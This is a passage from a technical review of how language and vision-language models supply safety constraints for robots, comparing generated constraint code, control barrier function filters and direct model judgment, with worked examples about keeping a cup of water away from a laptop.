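More points reduce the risk, and with 10,000 per rule a run still took only 19 to 26 seconds. The planner could avoid the problem by calling the generated function at each position, but Seffo and colleagues use points because existing mapping software can handle them. Either way, their search checks only the positions along a route, not the stretches between them. A second planner steers the robot through those stretches, so it must also be given the imaginary obstacles.

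The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the function matches what the user meant. The fireplace prompt gives a heat intensity of 1,000, a safe limit of 50 and a dissipation factor of 0.5, but no formula. If the model assumes that heat falls with distance *d* as 1000*e*<sup>−0.5*d*</sup>, the robot has to stay 6 m away. If the model uses *d*² in the exponent instead, 2.4 m is enough, but A* would give the same guarantee in both cases.

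The kitchen function has a similar weakness. It forbids the area around the entrance, which keeps out a robot that starts elsewhere. But a robot already in the kitchen when the raccoon arrives would break no rule by staying, and the forbidden entrance would stop it from leaving.

### From unsafe relations to shapes

Brunke and colleagues apply prohibitions to the commands sent to a real arm instead of to a planned path. Their safety filter works the same way whether a person or a trained policy sends the commands.

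Before the arm moves, GPT-4o answers short questions about the held object and each object in the scene: which spatial relations between them are unsafe, whether the arm should be cautious near the scene object, and whether the held object may rotate. For a held cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above" as the unsafe relation, "caution" and "constrained rotation". The filter queries GPT-4o about each relation several times and uses the majority answer.

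People wrote the geometry for all 12 relations in advance. For "above", software fits a superquadric, a smooth closed shape that can range from an ellipsoid to almost a box, around the laptop and the space over it. If *x*, *y* and *z* give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the shape, the software calculates

$$g=\left(\left|\frac{x}{a}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}+\left|\frac{y}{b}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2}\right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1}+\left|\frac{z}{c}\right|^{2/\epsilon_1}.$$

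Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the shape's half-widths, and ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> set how rounded it is. The value of *g* is 1 on the surface, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside.

The roundness matters at the corners. For a laptop that measures 34 × 24 cm, *a* is 17 cm and *b* is 12 cm. Suppose the gripper is above a corner of the laptop, halfway up the shape, 14 cm from the centre along the long side and 10 cm along the short side. With ε<sub>1</sub> = ε<sub>2</sub> = 1, the shape is an ellipsoid and *g* is 1.37, so the gripper counts as safe. With both values at 0.5, the shape is closer to a box and *g* is 0.94, so the filter treats the position as forbidden. Brunke and colleagues also fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen, because a single shape around an open laptop would forbid too much space.

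### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) turns a forbidden shape into a speed limit. Brunke and colleagues use *h* = *g* − 1, which is positive outside the shape, zero on its surface and negative inside. The filter has to keep *h* from becoming negative. It does this by limiting how fast *h* may fall:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h .$$

The dot means the rate of change over time, and α is a chosen positive number. *h* is allowed to fall quickly far from the shape, where it is large, but only slowly close to the shape and not at all on its surface.

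To see why this is enough, multiply *h* by *e*<sup>α*t*</sup> and take the rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(e^{\alpha t}h\bigr)=e^{\alpha t}\bigl(\dot h+\alpha h\bigr)\ge 0 .$$

The product never decreases, so it never drops below its starting value *h*(0). Dividing by *e*<sup>α*t*</sup> gives

$$h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

If the gripper starts outside the shape, the right-hand side is always positive, and the gripper never gets in.

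In one dimension, *h* can simply be the distance *x* from the gripper to the forbidden region. If *u* is the gripper's velocity, with negative values towards the region, the condition becomes *u* ≥ −α*x*. The filter sends the permitted velocity closest to the user's command:

$$u=\max(u_{\text{command}},\,-\alpha x).$$

Suppose α is 2 per second and the user pushes the cup towards the laptop at 0.2 m/s:

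| Distance to the region | Fastest approach allowed | Speed that the filter sends |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the cup is 10 cm from the region. One second later the cup is 1.4 cm away, and after another second it is 0.2 cm away. The user can pull the cup back at full speed at any point, because moving away increases *h*.

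The derivation assumes that the filter corrects the velocity continuously, but the real filter runs 45 times a second. If it holds each command until the next one, the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − α/45 at each step. With α = 2 the factor is 0.956, so the cup still never reaches the region. With α = 60 the factor is negative, and the cup enters the region in a single step. The proof also assumes that the arm moves exactly as commanded.

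On the real arm, the filter computes the smallest change to the commanded joint velocities that satisfies all the barrier conditions at once. Some conditions prevent collisions with the scene or the arm itself, and others enforce joint limits. Cautious movement lowers the rate at which the arm may approach a boundary. In one demonstration with a stack of books, Brunke and colleagues replaced α*h* with *h*² for normal movement and *h*²/4 for cautious movement. At *h* = 0.4, *h* may fall by at most 0.16 per second in normal movement and 0.04 per second in cautious movement.

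Brunke and colleagues still treat the rule against tilting the cup as a cost, because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permitted command. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but the filter may tilt the cup to help satisfy the other conditions.

### Missing rules and spurious rules

The barrier condition enforces whatever rules GPT-4o has chosen. To check those choices, Brunke and colleagues wrote a set of more than 50 correct rules and compared two ways of prompting. One prompt asked for all the rules at once, while the other method asked about each pair of object and relation separately. Precision is the share of reported rules that are correct, and recall is the share of correct rules that the model reports. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to a set with 100 correct rules:

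| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct rules found | Spurious rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One prompt | 29% | 78% | 78 | 191 |
| Separate prompts | 60% | 99% | 99 | 66 |

With separate prompts, the model would find 99 of the 100 correct rules. Only 60% of the rules it reports would be correct, so it would report 165 in total, 66 of them spurious. Missing only one rule in a hundred is good for safety, but each spurious rule can block a safe movement.

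The 99% may also overstate the prompt's accuracy. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on this same set of rules, so the result does not show how well the prompt works with new objects.

On the real arm, the team recorded 40 trajectories with the filter, five for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. No trajectory broke a rule that the system generated, but the team did not count violations of rules that GPT-4o missed.

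The team also did not count how often the filter blocked a safe movement. The closest evidence is a small study in which people moved a bottle by remote control. With the filter, they completed the task 132 times an hour and broke no rules, compared with 120 times an hour and 5% of the time in violation without it. The generated rules did not slow people down in that task, though many spurious rules on a cluttered table might.

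*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) tests prohibitions on a simulated wheeled robot. GPT-4o fills in a template with the type of rule, the object, a safety distance and speed limits. It did so correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. A filter then simulates possible movements and intervenes if the robot is about to break a rule.

The team compared two ways of marking the forbidden region in the camera image. The older one draws a box around the object, which often includes free floor, and the newer one uses a tighter outline. When the robot had to avoid something such as a rug or a swimming pool, an oversized region caused it to run out of time in 45% of runs with the box and 5% with the outline.

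Vague instructions also led to delays. When the user said only "be extra careful near stairs" or that fruit can fall from trees, the robot never broke the intended rule, but it reached its goal in only 60% of runs and ran out of time in the rest.

### A safety layer for a trained policy

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies such as OpenVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub> are trained networks with no cost function to edit at run time, but a filter can still correct their commands. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a filter, called AEGIS.

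When a task starts, a VLM identifies the one object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. An object detector and depth cameras locate the object, and software fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. At each control step, a barrier condition on the gap between the two ellipsoids limits the policy's command. This takes about 0.4 milliseconds, less than 2% of the step.

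The language model contributes less to AEGIS than to Brunke and colleagues' filter. It chooses which object to avoid, but the only rule is that the robot must not touch that object. AEGIS would therefore let the arm carry a cup of water over a laptop as long as the gripper kept clear of the laptop.

Hu and colleagues created a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, with 32 scenarios in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the way. They ran each scenario 50 times with the policy π<sub>0.5</sub>. When the policy controlled only the gripper's position, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. When the policy also controlled the gripper's rotation, collision-free runs rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success improved partly because the arm knocked over fewer objects that then hid or blocked the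 target.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the VLM names the right object and each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. However, the software discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the obstacle's centre to remove errors, which can leave part of the obstacle outside its ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to wrong names, inaccurate locations and lost points. The barrier protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can also hit things.

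Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, tested how much protecting the whole arm helps. They reran the AEGIS code with stricter collision detection and gave it the correct name of each obstacle. Their own filter builds its barrier from a 3D map of all occupied space, and covers every part of the arm as well as the object it holds. The table shows percentages of 1,600 simulated runs:

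| Method | Task success | No collision | Success without collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 49.1 | 23.1 | 18.3 |
| AEGIS | 68.1 | 73.0 | 54.4 |
| Whole arm, without held object | 52.2 | 76.7 | 38.0 |
| Whole arm and held object | 55.5 | 91.2 | 52.1 |

AEGIS still had a collision in 27% of runs even with the correct object to avoid, so wrong names cannot explain all its failures. Including the held object made a large difference, which also matters for a cup that sticks out beyond the gripper. But the safer filter finished fewer tasks than AEGIS, and the two completed tasks without collision at about the same rate. In some failures, the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked. An owner might accept that trade if protecting the laptop matters more than clearing the table.

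### When the filter has no good command

A filter that checks only the next command cannot plan a detour. In the one-dimensional example, if the policy keeps pushing the cup straight at the laptop, the cup nearly stops at the edge of the forbidden region, even if there is a clear path around it. STPR's search would find that path or report that none exists.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, reduce this problem by looking ten actions ahead. The policy generates these actions together, refining them from random noise in several steps. After each step, the system predicts where the gripper would go and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier conditions along the whole path. The policy then continues refining the corrected actions, so it can adapt to the changes.

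On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed 81.6% of tasks. On long tasks, its success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. The comparison favours the newer method, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator. Their AEGIS figures match those published by Hu and colleagues, in whose tests AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images.

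Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for instance when an object slides towards an arm that is already close to something else. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, built a filter on top of AEGIS that sends the policy's original command in such cases and records that it did so, which means the prohibition has no effect at that moment. Partly for this reason, they treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and do not claim a guarantee for moving hazards.

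The new filter protects the gripper, wrist and forearm, and uses camera images to follow the hazard as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, collisions fell from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%. When the hazard slid 150 mm and stopped, the arm collided in 40.2% of runs with AEGIS and 24.5% with the new filter. On a small real arm, the filter reduced the runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16.

Stopping the arm instead of sending the original command would often be right for a cup beside a stationary laptop, but it would not help if the hazard were moving towards the arm.

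## Asking the model to judge directly

Supporters of direct judgment have a vision-language model assess a scene or motion without writing code, because it could account for details that a generated function omits. For example, a function that forbids holding a cup above a laptop still forbids it when the cup has a tight lid, because no variable records the lid. A vision-language model given an image of the scene could detect the lid and allow the shorter route over the laptop, even if nobody had thought of lids beforehand.

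*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* adds that many failures cannot be defined by a fixed distance. For example, a robot may make a stack unstable or put a heavy item on a fragile surface.

Turning a judgment into a formula can also lose part of it, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro missed far more hazards when Sosa Guzmán and colleagues made it choose from fixed spatial relations. However, a direct judgment must also be converted into a score, a choice or a command before a robot can act on it.

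### Scores and comparisons

The simplest method measures how well a camera image matches a sentence. A network turns each into a list of numbers, and the reward is higher when the lists are more alike. Other methods show the image to a VLM and ask for a score, or show it two images and ask which is closer to the goal.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every state, so comparisons require another step. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, train a small network whose rewards agree with the VLM's choices. If the network gives images *a* and *b* the rewards *r*<sub>a</sub> and *r*<sub>b</sub>, it predicts that the VLM will prefer *b* with probability

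$$P(b\succ a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_b-r_a)}}.$$

With rewards of 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88. If the VLM chooses *a*, training brings the two rewards closer together. After training, the small network supplies a reward at every step, but an engineer cannot search it for a line about the laptop.

Special training can improve the scores. *RoboReward* (2026) used VLM scores to train a real arm on two tasks, including opening a drawer. Scores from a specialised model with 8 billion parameters improved the policy much more than scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, but human scores worked best. In simulated manipulation tasks, *Large Reward Models* (2026) found that special training raised success by 4.6 percentage points when the model scored progress. Adding three kinds of judgment together gave 55.3% success, less than any one alone. A reward calculated from the simulator's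 exact state gave 60.7%.

### Choosing among arrows

A VLM can also choose the robot's next movement. Nasiriany, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *PIVOT*, turned this into a multiple-choice question:

1. Software draws about ten possible movements on the camera image as numbered arrows.
2. The VLM, GPT-4V in most tests, picks the most promising numbers.
3. Software draws new arrows close to the chosen ones, and the VLM picks again.
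4. After a few rounds, the robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

To reduce mistakes, the software can run the whole process three times in parallel. With three rounds per run, one movement takes at least nine calls to the model.

The main tests used a real wheeled robot with an arm. With one round and one run, the robot never grasped a drink can, while three rounds and three parallel runs raised its success rate to 67%. The only task that mentioned avoidance was driving to a bench without hitting an obstacle. Success there was 25% with a single call, 75% with three parallel runs, and 50% when each of those runs also had three rounds. These figures are all multiples of 25%, which suggests about four trials per setting, too few to rank the settings reliably.

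Nasiriany and colleagues found that none of the models they tested could reliably choose movements by depth. This matters for the laptop rule because an arrow that crosses the laptop in a picture may lead above it or behind it. The VLM also sometimes gave sensible reasoning and then picked the wrong arrow, so its explanation didn't reliably match its choice. Larger versions of Gemini did better than smaller ones, and current models probably make fewer of these errors.

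### A filter that takes the rule as a sentence

The filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* correct a policy's commands, as a control barrier function does, but they receive the constraint as text. The vision-language part of the policy π<sub>0.5</sub> combines the camera images, the constraint text and the arm's position into one list of numbers. A trained network called a critic uses this list to estimate how safe each command is.

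The critic looks ahead. Let *h*(*s*) be the robot's distance from the forbidden object in state *s*, minus the smallest distance allowed, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* leads to. Apart from a discount on later steps, the critic learns to estimate

$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{h(s),\ \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

which is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the margin is 5 cm now, and the two available actions lead to states with values of 3 cm and −1 cm. The value of the present state is 3 cm. If both actions led to −1 cm, the value would be −1 cm, because a collision would already be unavoidable. When the policy's command has too low a value, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

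With this method, the robot operates without written code but still needs it for training. People wrote the formula for *h* and calculated its value from exact positions in the simulator because the VLMs the team tested were not reliable enough to supply it.

In one task, a simulated arm had to deliver a block without touching the objects named in the sentence. The filter reduced runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. The filter responded to the wording. When the controller in the delivery task drove the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the sentence named that object and 74% if it did not. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the arm touched the named one in 52% of runs.

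Adding the constraint to the policy's own instruction would be simpler, but the team reports that this can have little effect on what π<sub>0.5</sub> does.

### Can a model see that a rule is broken?

The same team asked eleven VLMs whether a robot was breaking a stated rule, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The test used 250 simulated images with a violation and 250 without. The table gives six of the results as percentages:

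| Model | Violations caught | Safe images accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2 | 77.6 |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Gemini had the best overall accuracy, at 75.8%, but a robot in normal use would break rules much less often than the one in the test. If 100 of 10,000 images showed a violation, Gemini would catch 56 of them, miss 44, and raise 475 false alarms at the rates measured in the test. Only about one alarm in ten would be real. At ten images per second, there would be a false alarm about every two seconds.

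Part of the difficulty seems to be basic perception. The best model correctly named the object in the gripper 74% of the time and the object closest to the gripper 73% of the time. Using sequences of ten images did not help, and the best model recognised only 38% of the sequences that contained a violation.

A program given exact positions would have caught nearly all these violations, because the correct labels came from the simulator's records. A program that relied on an object detector would also make mistakes, but the team did not test one. Newer models may do better. GPT-6 missed few hazards in the tests by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, although predicting what could go wrong in a scene is a different task from seeing whether the arm has just touched a bottle.

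### Consistency

A generated function always returns the same number for the same inputs, but a VLM's answer can change with the order of the images or with details irrelevant to the task. Wu and colleagues found that the model favoured whichever image came second under an earlier prompt, and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. They reduced both errors by having it describe each image separately before comparing them.

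They also let the model decline to answer. In a test with five VLMs, they took pairs of images from recordings of a robot doing a task and asked which image showed more progress. The results depended on how far apart the two images were:

| Frames between the images | No answer | Correct when answering |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
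| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The models were very accurate when the difference was easy to see. When the images were nearly identical, they usually gave no answer, and the answers they did give were not much better than guesses.

Judgments about safety were less accurate than these judgments about progress. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven models, picking the safer of two images 65.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the pairs showed two safe or two unsafe scenes, which made this test harder in one respect.

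Small inconsistencies in a model's scores can mislead a policy in training. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) points out that nobody has tuned VLM scores to change smoothly from one robot state to the next. Suppose a cup moves steadily towards its target, and a model scores three successive images at 6, 7 and 5. If the reward is the change in score, the policy gains 1 point for the first movement and loses 2 for the second, although both were equally good.

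### Delay and price per decision

A 10 Hz controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The table applies some measured times to such a controller and to a million training steps with one decision each:

| Source of the decision | Time per decision | Controller steps that pass | Time for a million decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AEGIS's barrier formula | 0.0004 s | less than 1 | 7 minutes |
| Learned filter, using its safe action directly | 0.043 s | less than 1 | 12 hours |
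| Learned filter, choosing among sampled actions | 0.22 s | 2 | 2.5 days |
| InternVL3-78B comparing two images | 29.9 s | 299 | 346 days |

The last figure comes from Wu and colleagues, who ran that model on their own graphics processors. Even a model that answered in one second would be ten steps late. In that second, a cup moving at 0.2 m/s would travel 20 cm, more than half the length of a 34 cm laptop.

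Slow judgments matter less during training, because many copies of a model can run at once and the simulator can pause for them. Running 100 copies cuts the 346 days to about three and a half. Querying the model less often also saves time. Wu and colleagues request 40 comparisons for every 10,000 steps, so a million steps require 4,000 comparisons, which take about 33 hours.

Providers of language models usually charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. Suppose each judgment uses 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $1:

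| Use of the model | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 Hz controller, per hour | 36 million | $36 |
| A million training steps, one judgment each | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| A million training steps, 4,000 judgments | 4 million | $4 |
| *Eureka*'s search for one task | 663,000 | $0.66 |

A different price per token would change all four costs in proportion. Judging every training step would still use about 1,500 times as many tokens as Eureka's search. But token counts don't include policy training, and Eureka has to train a policy for every reward program that runs, while a method based on comparisons trains only one.

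### Using the model once to write a program

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for replacing repeated VLM queries with code: the queries are costly, the VLM's answers vary, and nobody can inspect or verify the rewards it gives.

Their system, VLM-CaR, shows GPT-4 one image of the start of a task and one of the goal. The model works out what the task is, divides it into sub-tasks, and writes programs that find the relevant objects in an image and check whether each sub-task is complete. For a simulated arm that pushes a block towards a target, it wrote the reward

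$$r=\frac{d_{\text{initial}}-d_{\text{current}}}{d_{\text{initial}}},$$

where *d* is the distance between the block and the target. A block that starts 40 cm away earns 0.75 when it is 10 cm away.

Software then tests the programs on two recordings of an expert and 100 recordings of random behaviour. The programs must report every sub-task as complete in the expert recordings, but may do so in only a small share of the random ones. If a program fails, the model rewrites it. Most programs needed a few attempts, and one that had to find an M-shaped object failed 11 times.

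Policies generally learned faster with the code-based rewards than with a reward for final success alone. Venuto and colleagues did not train any policies on direct VLM scores, so their results support the argument about cost but do not show that code gives better rewards than direct scoring.

The programs recognise objects mainly by colour and shape, and shadows or overlapping objects can cause errors. A program that searches for a grey rectangle could identify a tray as the laptop, although the VLM that wrote it might easily tell them apart. Asking the VLM to judge directly might preserve that ability.

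### Code and judgment on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues ran the closest comparison so far, on six simulated arm tasks. The code followed the method of *Text2Reward*, and InternVL3-78B made the comparisons. The figures are success rates near the end of training, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Generated code | VLM comparisons | Code, then VLM comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a drawer | 34.8% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
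| Close a drawer | 95.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Press a button | 53.7% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 8.9% | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Close a door | 99.8% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Open a window | 87.7% | 69.2% | 84.9% |
| Average | 63.4% | 65.1% | 88.9% |

Code and comparisons were nearly tied on average, but code did much better with the button and comparisons did much better with the ball. The simpler method of matching images to a sentence averaged only 14.9%.

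These averages also depend on how the team trained the policies. A method that chose its image pairs differently and used the simulator's true reward to decide each comparison averaged 51.4% success, lower than with the VLM's imperfect choices. Searching through many reward programs, as in Eureka, might have raised the result for code, but the study did not include such a search. It also measured only task completion, so it provides no evidence about which method would protect a laptop.

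Seffo and colleagues did test hazards, with a simulated wheeled robot. They gave GPT-4o and o3-mini-high an annotated view of the house from above and had them draw the path themselves. The table compares this with STPR, in which a model writes the prohibition and a search algorithm finds the path:

| Scenario | Generated code | GPT-4o draws the path | o3-mini-high draws the path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
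| Security camera | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden hole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal in the kitchen | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Fireplace | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Some of GPT-4o's paths went through walls, and in the fireplace scenario it sometimes drew a path after outputting that none existed. GPT-4o took 24 to 34 seconds, and o3-mini-high took 37 seconds to 4 minutes.

The gap is large, but it is weak evidence against direct judgment. The model that wrote the code received exact coordinates as text, while the models that drew paths had to work from a picture. All of these models are also old by late 2026.

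The code in the main test came from a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, but this probably matters less. When Seffo and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini-high write the code instead, both succeeded in every scenario, so they could express the rules correctly when they had the numbers. It is still unclear how much of their failure came from the picture and how much from having to draw a path. Many systems based on direct judgment would not require the model to draw, because it would only accept or reject a route that a planner had found.

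### Code at every step, judgment now and then

The last column of Wu and colleagues' results shows the benefit of combining a generated code reward with one learned from a VLM's comparisons. Their system, SPEAR, starts training with the code reward, which uses simple measurements such as the distance between the gripper and the drawer. This gets the arm to the drawer, so the VLM has meaningful attempts to compare. When the code reward stops rising, training switches to the learned reward.

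SPEAR also uses a small network to predict whether the VLM can tell two images apart, and favours pairs that are likely to get a useful answer. In a test on the drawer task without the generated reward, this reduced the comparisons needed to reach 30% success from 1,640 to 960, and the time from 13.6 hours to 9.1.

The team then trained a real arm on three tasks, with 500 to 720 comparisons for each. During exploration, the arm sometimes pushed objects too hard, so Wu and colleagues restricted where it could go and added a small penalty for movements that an obstacle blocked. People wrote both safeguards, and neither depended on the VLM's judgment.

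In *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the model judges only the start of each attempt. It divides the task into sub-goals, decides which are already complete, and writes functions that list an object's possible positions when a sub-goal is complete and when it is incomplete. A tracker follows the objects, and software compares their positions with these lists to update the estimates of which sub-goals are complete.

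Zhao and colleagues compared this with asking the same VLM about the sub-goals at every step, using three VLMs and four simulated tasks. The combined method needed 77% to 88% fewer queries, and the share of sub-goals it judged correctly was 6 to 41 percentage points higher. It saved between 1% and 80% of the time, because tracking also takes time. In training, the method also did better than either VLM-CaR's code or VLM comparisons. But it assumes that the first image shows every relevant object, so it would not react to a wine glass that someone put down later.

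A robot could instead have the model review the scene at intervals while code checks every step. Suppose a review starts every 10 seconds and takes 5 seconds. A new hazard that the code does not cover would go undetected for 10 seconds on average and 15 at most. In 15 seconds, a cup moving at 0.2 m/s could travel 3 m. Periodic reviews suit conditions that change slowly, such as whether the cup has a lid. For sudden changes, the robot needs fast perception and a rule that already covers the new object.

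Designers also have to decide whether the model can lift prohibitions or only add them. If it can only add them, a wrong verdict may block a safe path but cannot remove the laptop rule. The robot then has to take the longer route even when the cup has a lid. If the model can also lift prohibitions, a lidded cup can take the short route, but one mistaken verdict could send an open cup over the keyboard.

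### A comparison on equal terms

To settle whether code or direct judgment is safer, researchers would have to test one current model both ways, with the same images and measured object positions. In one condition, the model would write a constraint function for the planner. In the other, it would accept or reject paths that the same planner proposed.

The hazards would also have to be the same. Some should depend only on position, such as an open cup above a laptop, and others on details that position does not capture, such as a loose lid. Each hazard should have a safe counterpart. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* already matches scenes this way for simulated mobile robots by putting different obstacles in the same place and measuring distance from surface to surface.

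The code-writing model would also see the image, so it could leave out the laptop rule when the cup has a tight lid. The test should therefore include changes that happen after the model writes the code, such as someone removing the lid, because direct judgment should have its clearest advantage there. Researchers would need to count missed hazards and false rejections, repeat each judgment to see whether it changes, and let the arm keep moving while the model answers so that the test includes the delay.

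The test would have to be much larger than existing ones, such as Seffo and colleagues' test of four scenarios. If one method missed 5% of hazards and the other missed 10%, researchers would need about 435 independent hazardous scenes per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

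## Checking generated constraint code before the robot moves

A major argument for having a language model write constraint code, instead of judging each scene directly, is that an engineer can test the code before the robot moves. A constraint function is usually short, gives the same output for the same input, and makes explicit which quantities it depends on. Supporters conclude that tests, proofs and human review can make it trustworthy. Critics reply that every check compares the code with examples or rules that somebody supplied, so the checks miss hazards that nobody thought of.

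Suppose a laptop measures 34 × 24 cm and a model writes this function, with distances in metres:

```
def allowed(cup, laptop):
    dx = abs(cup.x - laptop.x)
    dy = abs(cup.y - laptop.y)
    return dx > 0.17 or dy > 0.12
```

It returns `True` when the centre of the cup is beyond one of the laptop's edges. For each of seven checks, the table gives a faulty version that would pass:

| Check | Faulty version that passes | What goes wrong |
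|---|---|---|
| The code runs | `return max(dx - 0.17, dy - 0.12)` | Above the laptop the result is a negative number, which Python treats as true, so the cup may go there |
| Inputs and outputs have the right form | `return dx < 0.17 and dy < 0.12` | The rule is backwards and allows the cup only above the laptop |
| It classifies known examples correctly | `return dx**2 + dy**2 > 0.12**2` | The forbidden circle covers 55% of the laptop, which is enough if every example lies near the middle |
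| It behaves in simulation | The original | Simulated laptops all face the same way, but turning a real one by 90 degrees leaves 29% of it unprotected |
| A solver proves a property | The original | The property concerns the cup's centre, so a cup 8 cm wide can overhang the keyboard by almost 4 cm |
| A monitor watches the motion | The original, after the line `if laptop is None: return True` | The arm blocks the camera's view of the laptop as it reaches over it, and the monitor raises no alarm |
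| A person reads it | The original | The perception software reports the laptop's corner as its position, so the rule protects only a quarter of it |

Three of these rows need no change to the code. In those rows, the function is wrong because of the desk, the cup or the perception software, none of which appears in its four lines.

### Code that runs and commands that fit

The easiest check is to run the code and see whether it crashes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and reports that developers either rank model-written rules by a task measure, as *Eureka* does with its fitness score, or test only that the rules execute. Running the code catches misspelled names and missing imports, but it misses a program that allows every motion, because that program also runs without errors.

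Checks on inputs and outputs limit what a model can make a robot do. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets Claude Sonnet 4 control a real arm only through a fixed set of typed commands. A pouring command has to name a target container, a tilt angle and a duration. Software rejects the command if a field is missing or has the wrong type, if a number is out of range, or if the cameras have not found the target. The model never writes a position or a path. A planner builds the motion from a template and replays it in a 3D reconstruction of the scene, and the arm moves only if the whole motion is reachable and free of collisions.

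On four pouring tasks with ten trials each, the arm succeeded in 72.5% of trials, compared with 50% when it ran a hand-written script. These figures do not show how much the command checks contributed, because every version that used a language model included them. Removing retries of failed steps made the largest measured difference, lowering the success rate to 25%.

The collision check depends on an accurate reconstruction of the scene. In a separate test, the arm put fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the other, the perception software misjudged a position near the edge of the camera's view, so a motion that was clear in the reconstruction caused a collision. The checks also would not protect a laptop from water, because a command with a real target and a permitted tilt can still move the cup over the keyboard.

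*SAGE* (2026) describes a gate for whole plans. Before each step, software checks its preconditions, such as whether the robot has located an object before picking it up or whether a container is open before the robot puts something in it. Across four language models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 steps that broke a precondition. On an independent benchmark, it made plans more valid but did not change their correctness. Preconditions of this kind also don't rule out carrying a cup over a laptop.

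### How PROCO tests a cost function

Known examples can expose errors of meaning, such as the reversed comparison in the table. The most developed version of this check is PROCO, which Xue and colleagues published in May 2026. It trains a policy entirely from recordings, for cases where trial and error would be too dangerous. Careful operators stop the robot before an accident, so the recordings contain few or no accidents to learn from, and a language model has to supply the missing knowledge as a cost function:

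1. The prompt explains what each number in the robot's observations means and states the safety rule in words. It asks for a cautious cost function that also flags near misses.
2. Software tests the function on the recordings. It must flag all of up to 100 unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones.
3. If the function fails, the model receives the percentage and writes a new version. After ten queries without success, the system adopts the candidate that came closest.

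The upper limit of 30% rules out a function that flags everything. The lower limit keeps the function cautious, which helps later in training. PROCO trains a model of the robot's motion, uses it to predict one step from each recorded state, and labels the predicted state with the cost function. With a wider danger zone, more of these predictions end inside it, so the policy can learn to avoid states that are still safe but from which an accident can no longer be avoided.

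In one task, a simulated robot had to stay at least 0.3 m from hazards. The model's first function used 0.3 m and flagged 2% of the safe samples. When told to be more cautious, the model doubled the distance to 0.6 m, and the function flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 m, a distance set by the quota and not by anything about the hazard. Similarly, if the cup seldom came near the laptop in the recordings, the model would have to forbid a large harmless area of the table to reach 10%.

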